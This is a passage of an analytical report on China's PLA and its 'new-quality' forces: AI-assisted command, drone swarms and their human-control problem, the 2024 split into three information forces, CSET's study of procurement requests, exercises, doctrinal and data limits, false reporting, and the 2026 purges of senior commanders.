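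In May 2020 a writer in *PLA Daily* warned that human supervision might weaken or disappear. Faster decisions would leave an opponent less time to respond and strengthen the temptation to strike first, and a machine's misjudgement at the strategic level could be devastating. Sheng and colleagues also warn that even developers cannot fully explain how an AI system reaches a decision, and that false data or a single failure could spread through a whole network. They want people to keep ultimate control, with manual review points and an automatic handover to a person whenever the system's confidence is low.

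That safeguard is hard to combine with the kill net. Wang and Yan want swarms that rely less on orders from the rear and can fight without outside communications. A drone that has lost its link cannot refer a doubtful decision to anyone, so someone must decide before the battle whether it should break off or fire in such cases.

Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to maintain human control over weapons, as Reuters noted in a 2025 review of procurement records, patents and research papers. The review also found two dozen tenders and patents for drones that would recognize and track targets and work in formation with little human intervention. These documents do not prove that the PLA has such drones. Nor do they strictly contradict the promise, because "human control" could mean only that people write the rules beforehand, a standard almost any autonomous weapon can meet. A swarm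 cut off from its operators could not meet a stricter standard that required a person to approve each attack.

Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, reports that PLA researchers see AI-assisted command as central to future war but still distant, because they lack trustworthy data and worry about bias and reliability. Nouwens suggests that corruption among senior officers could still make it attractive to the leadership, who could use it to bypass commanders whose loyalty is in doubt. AI-assisted command would also raise the risk of escalation, because it would be harder to understand how the PLA had reached a decision and what data it had used.

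## How much has the PLA built, and what holds it back?

The PLA has not fought a war for decades and has never used its current weapons and organization in one, so the new forces have no combat record. Exercises are the next best evidence, because units at least have to operate the equipment. Reorganizations prove that a force exists on paper and has a commander. Procurement requests show what the PLA wants to acquire. Parades and television demonstrations include only what the PLA is willing to show.

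The fullest outside assessment is the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, which was published in December 2025 and mostly covers 2024. It uses the Chinese slogan but says only that the PLA "seeks to field" new-quality combat forces.

### Three forces out of one

The clearest change is in organization. From 2016 the Strategic Support Force was the core of the PLA's information warfare effort. In April 2024 the leadership dissolved it and put three forces directly under the CMC:

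- The Aerospace Force tracks objects in space, gives warning of missile launches and supports most of China's national satellites, including the PLA's own.
- The Cyberspace Force handles cyber operations, electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance, and psychological and influence operations.
- The Information Support Force, which was new, runs the PLA's networks and communications and supplies strategic intelligence to the theatre commands, the regional headquarters that would direct a war.

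The Information Support Force matters most for systems confrontation because it maintains the connections that everything else depends on. Xi attended its founding ceremony. The reform removed a layer of command between the CMC and the specialists, but three separate forces now have to coordinate work that one headquarters used to oversee. The Department of War thinks that the three forces were probably still dealing with the disruption when it wrote, and that the PLA has little experience combining cyber operations with other kinds of fighting.

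Drones have had no such reorganization, as far as outsiders can tell. No Chinese equivalent of Russia's separate unmanned force had come to light by late 2026, though the PLA could form one without announcing it. The drone units it publicizes belong to existing commands, such as the Xinjiang Military Command, whose troops appear in China Military Online's *UAV engages in reconnaissance training* (2026). This arrangement lets each service fit drones to its own work but makes common tactics and data links harder to enforce.

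### Parades and demonstrations

Unmanned equipment had its own group in the Beijing parade on 3 September 2025, with land, sea and air formations. The group included robotic vehicles for reconnaissance and mine clearance, unmanned submarines and boats, strike drones, and drones designed to fly beside crewed fighters. The Aerospace, Cyberspace and Information Support Forces marched as separate formations, and another group of vehicles represented information operations.

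A weapon shown in a parade may be a prototype rather than something troops use regularly. Spectators cannot see its software or data links, and they cannot tell how many more the PLA owns or whether its crews can repair it. Parades show even less about cyber troops, whose main assets are code and access to other people's networks.

The Department of War found that the AI features on offer at the November 2024 Zhuhai air show were either promises about the future or modest functions for narrow tasks. Chinese unmanned systems advertised as using AI generally still needed people to program fixed targets beforehand, steer them by remote control or provide a lot of other input.

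Chinese claims have grown since then. On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV described a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to the Asia Society (2026) and Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). The soldier's control would be limited. According to DroneXL (2026), the soldier would normally set objectives and watch the swarm's status while algorithms fly the drones, prevent collisions and share out the tasks. Nobody could fly 200 aircraft by hand if the automation failed. DroneXL also thinks the test almost certainly took place in clear skies over mapped ground, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

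China Electronics Technology Group, the state radar maker, says one person can run its 96-drone swarm. Its engineers claimed on state television that the drones could finish a mission together "even with zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). In March, state media showed another swarm, Atlas, going through the whole sequence from reconnaissance to strike, EurAsian Times (2026) reported.

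The number of drones per operator matters less than whether a swarm that flies well in a test still works when an enemy jams its links and shoots at it. The engineers' "zero signal" claim addresses jamming, but it comes from the product's developer. None of these accounts includes a result from a test against a capable opponent.

### Nine thousand requests

Procurement documents are better evidence of intent, because the PLA writes them for suppliers rather than foreign audiences. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from the research centre CSET, examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. An earlier CSET study looked instead at who won contracts.

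Probasco and colleagues selected the requests using the earlier study's method and kept its broad definition of "AI-related". They translated the requests with a language model, then read a large subset and checked the Chinese text of the ones they analysed. The study concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. It leaves most robots, autonomous vehicles and satellites to later papers, so it covers drones in much less depth.

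Most of the requests had small budgets, and many wanted the work finished within three to six months. None was for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting by buying many cheap trials, expecting some to fail and finding out quickly which ones do. Many notices also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some of the start-ups that this approach should attract. The rule was not universal, since the PLA also asked for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

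Some requests were for systems that would predict unrest or political tension from news and social media. Another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and only a few were for checking the damage after a strike.

Many of the naval requests dealt with submarines, an area where the United States has a long-standing advantage. The PLA wanted AI to recognize vessels from sonar, produce three-dimensional images of small underwater objects, and map the noise, salinity and temperature of the sea to help detect anything unusual. It also sought algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit and orientation, and a "fake sample library" of video, audio and text in at least ten languages that operators could use to put one person's face on another's body. A request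 for base security listed over 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translating glasses.

These documents have serious limits, most of which Probasco and colleagues acknowledge. They exclude secret purchases and do not show whether any supplier delivered a working product. Many requests involved several tasks or gave too little detail, so the study does not count them by type, and the emphasis on submarines is the researchers' impression. Some of the wording is also ambiguous. In the space requests, the Chinese word for "target" can simply mean an object, and an "algorithm" may be ordinary orbital mechanics without AI.

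Other researchers will also struggle to check the findings, because the original notices are no longer online and the study does not identify the ones it quotes. Readers cannot calculate a success rate by comparing the requests with the contract awards in the earlier study, because the collection mixes early notices of intent with formal tenders and could include a single project more than once.

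### Drones in training

Drones have become a routine part of PLA training, including some training around Taiwan. In October 2024, a Rocket Force drone unit provided reconnaissance during Joint Sword-2024B, an exercise that simulated a blockade of the island. The Department of War says this was the first time such a unit had done so in an exercise aimed at Taiwan. In August 2026, the CCP Central Committee's newspaper, *People's Daily*, described unmanned operations as a new way for the Rocket Force to get information about its targets. Using a drone to find a target for a missile crew that cannot see it is the simplest useful version of the "kill net".

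Liang (2026), in *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut*, describes footage of three types of Air Force drone that supply intelligence to the Army, Navy and Rocket Force. Two of them return from a forward position, and the GJ-3A, an armed reconnaissance drone, takes over the surveillance. The footage comes from a documentary series about the PLA, so the filmmakers presumably chose it to impress viewers.

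China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) shows ground troops training with robot dogs and small drones. The Navy has practised defending ships against drones. In footage from January 2026, an opposing force sent waves of attack drones at ships from very low altitude, and the crews responded with missiles and other interceptors, according to the Asia Society.

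These reports show that several services use drones outside the laboratory. None of them covers how many drones got through, how many targets the crews missed or what happened when the links failed. It is much harder to judge how well those services would share information in a battle.

Cyber operations come closest to a real test. The Department of War says that the Chinese state-sponsored campaign Volt Typhoon "burrowed into" American critical infrastructure, though it does not attribute the campaign to the Cyberspace Force. Staying hidden in a foreign network takes skill, but disrupting a defended military network when a commander chooses is a different task. China reportedly failed to penetrate the Taiwanese military's internet systems during the Joint Sword-2024B exercise.

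The table sets out the Department of War's main judgements in the four fields.

| Field | Progress | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Experiments in intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and unmanned systems | Unfinished theory and doctrine; limited access to the best chips |
| Unmanned systems | Many new aircraft types; growing use in exercises | Heavy reliance on human operators or preset targets |
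| Cyber | Access to critical networks; ability to disrupt a gas pipeline, for example, for days or weeks | Little experience of joint combat operations |
| Space | More than 500 satellites able to collect intelligence; jammers, lasers and anti-satellite missiles | Debris from missile attacks could endanger China's own satellites |

The satellite figure does not match other numbers in the same report, which gives more than 359 such satellites in January 2024 and 67 launches during the year, or about 426 in total. The two totals probably use different definitions. Even the lower one is a large operational fleet, and on this evidence the space and cyber forces are well ahead of the "intelligent" drone units.

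### Doctrine, data and moving targets

Drone tactics in Ukraine can change within months, but the PLA has traditionally issued doctrine in generations, the last two of which began in 1999 and 2020. PLA leaders have complained that they cannot make rolling updates, according to the Department of War. In response, the PLA is testing new concepts in war games, simulations and exercises while studying both sides in Ukraine. That should help commanders try out ideas, but the PLA still has to turn the results into doctrine for drone units before the technology changes again.

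Chinese experts have long known about the technical problems. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a CSET review of 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022, found concerns about data, networks and testing, among other things. Those articles predate DeepSeek's models and the Information Support Force. Chinese companies have since narrowed the gap with the best American language models, and the PLA can buy their products. The PLA has also asked for tools to combine data from different sensors and to connect mixed swarms, and its short contracts let it test more products.

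These are sensible remedies for the problems in the older articles. But a unit that requests a data-fusion system either lacks one or is dissatisfied with the one it has. Better language models also do not provide realistic recordings of American submarines, and in 2025 Nouwens still found PLA researchers complaining about untrustworthy data.

The difficulty shows most in attacks on targets that move or appear unexpectedly. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, concludes that the PLA could have serious trouble finding, hitting and assessing targets it has not planned for. The Department of War separately expects the PLA to struggle to judge the damage from a missile strike in time to order another, because this requires such close coordination between the services. A kill net has to attack unplanned targets and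 assess damage quickly all the time.

Jones and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, and they relied partly on interviews with military operators from the United States, Taiwan and other countries wary of China. They acknowledge that the PLA has improved almost across the board. They think its standing joint commands should make cooperation easier, although command habits will take longer to change than the formal structure.

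### Can the PLA trust its own reports?

New-quality capabilities have no official unit of measurement, and false reporting makes them even harder to assess. According to the Department of War, He Weidong, then a vice-chair of the CMC, complained to military delegates in March 2024 about poor equipment and false reports to the commission. A year later, He Weidong had reportedly been detained. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, maintenance books and proficiency reports among the ways corruption could weaken the PLA in war.

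The PLA is trying to fix this with more measurement. It is developing simulations that compare units with the standards in its doctrine, and professional "blue forces" that copy the equipment, organization and tactics of the US military. The blue forces, which PLA writers call "whetstones", look more promising. Operators can enter false readiness figures into a simulation, but a defeat in an exercise is hard to hide from the troops who lost. Even so, blue forces will help only if losing commanders can report a defeat without ending their careers.

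### Officers and commissars

The PLA also lacks confidence in its officers' judgement, and Probasco and colleagues think this may be part of the reason it wants AI decision aids. To improve its officers, the National Defense University changed its joint command course in 2021, and in at least one version students must act as a theatre commander in three scenarios. Recruiters want more science and engineering graduates, but civilian employers often pay them better.

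Software could help a mediocre staff officer sort through reports faster, but it is a poor substitute for judgement. Somebody still has to notice when its recommendations are wrong, and that is hardest for the officers who need the most help.

The PLA's command structure could waste some of the speed that AI is supposed to provide. PLA units have both a commander and a political commissar, who represents the Party. Jones and colleagues expect this shared command to slow decisions and discourage initiative in combat. A drone swarm could presumably lose its target while the two officers reach agreement. Party leaders nevertheless regard shared command as a strength because it keeps the army loyal.

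### The purges

Zhang Youxia, whose November 2025 commentary condemned "two-faced individuals" in the ranks, was second only to Xi in the military hierarchy, according to AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026). CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026) reports that the authorities announced an investigation into Zhang in January 2026 and removed him from the CMC in August.

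On 21 September the Party leadership decided to expel Zhang and Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the CMC's Joint Staff Department, though a full meeting of the Central Committee still had to confirm the decision. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) says investigators accused them of disloyalty, forming cliques and taking huge bribes in return for promotions. The CMC had already expelled both men from the military, and their cases were to go to military prosecutors.

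They were far from the first. According to the Department of War's 2025 report, eight of the 42 military members whom the 2022 Party congress put on the Central Committee had lost their places or come under investigation. Every theatre command had lost senior leaders. Investigators had also targeted people in the arms industry, including the lead designer of the J-20 stealth fighter. According to the same report, corruption in procurement contributed to faulty lids on missile silos and possibly to the sinking of a new submarine at its pier.

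Beijing's official statement on Zhang and Liu said that the fight against corruption had made the army purer and more effective. That could be partly right, and the Department of War also expects short-term disruption but a possible long-term gain. An army that stops selling promotions should eventually get better officers, and honest procurement would give them equipment that works.

The effect of the purges depends on who fills the empty posts. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear whether the replacements are good at fighting or mainly loyal. The purges also work against the PLA's other remedies. The PLA can learn from the many small experiments that fail and from the exercises that blue forces sometimes win, but an officer who has watched several superiors disappear has good reason to report that everything went well.
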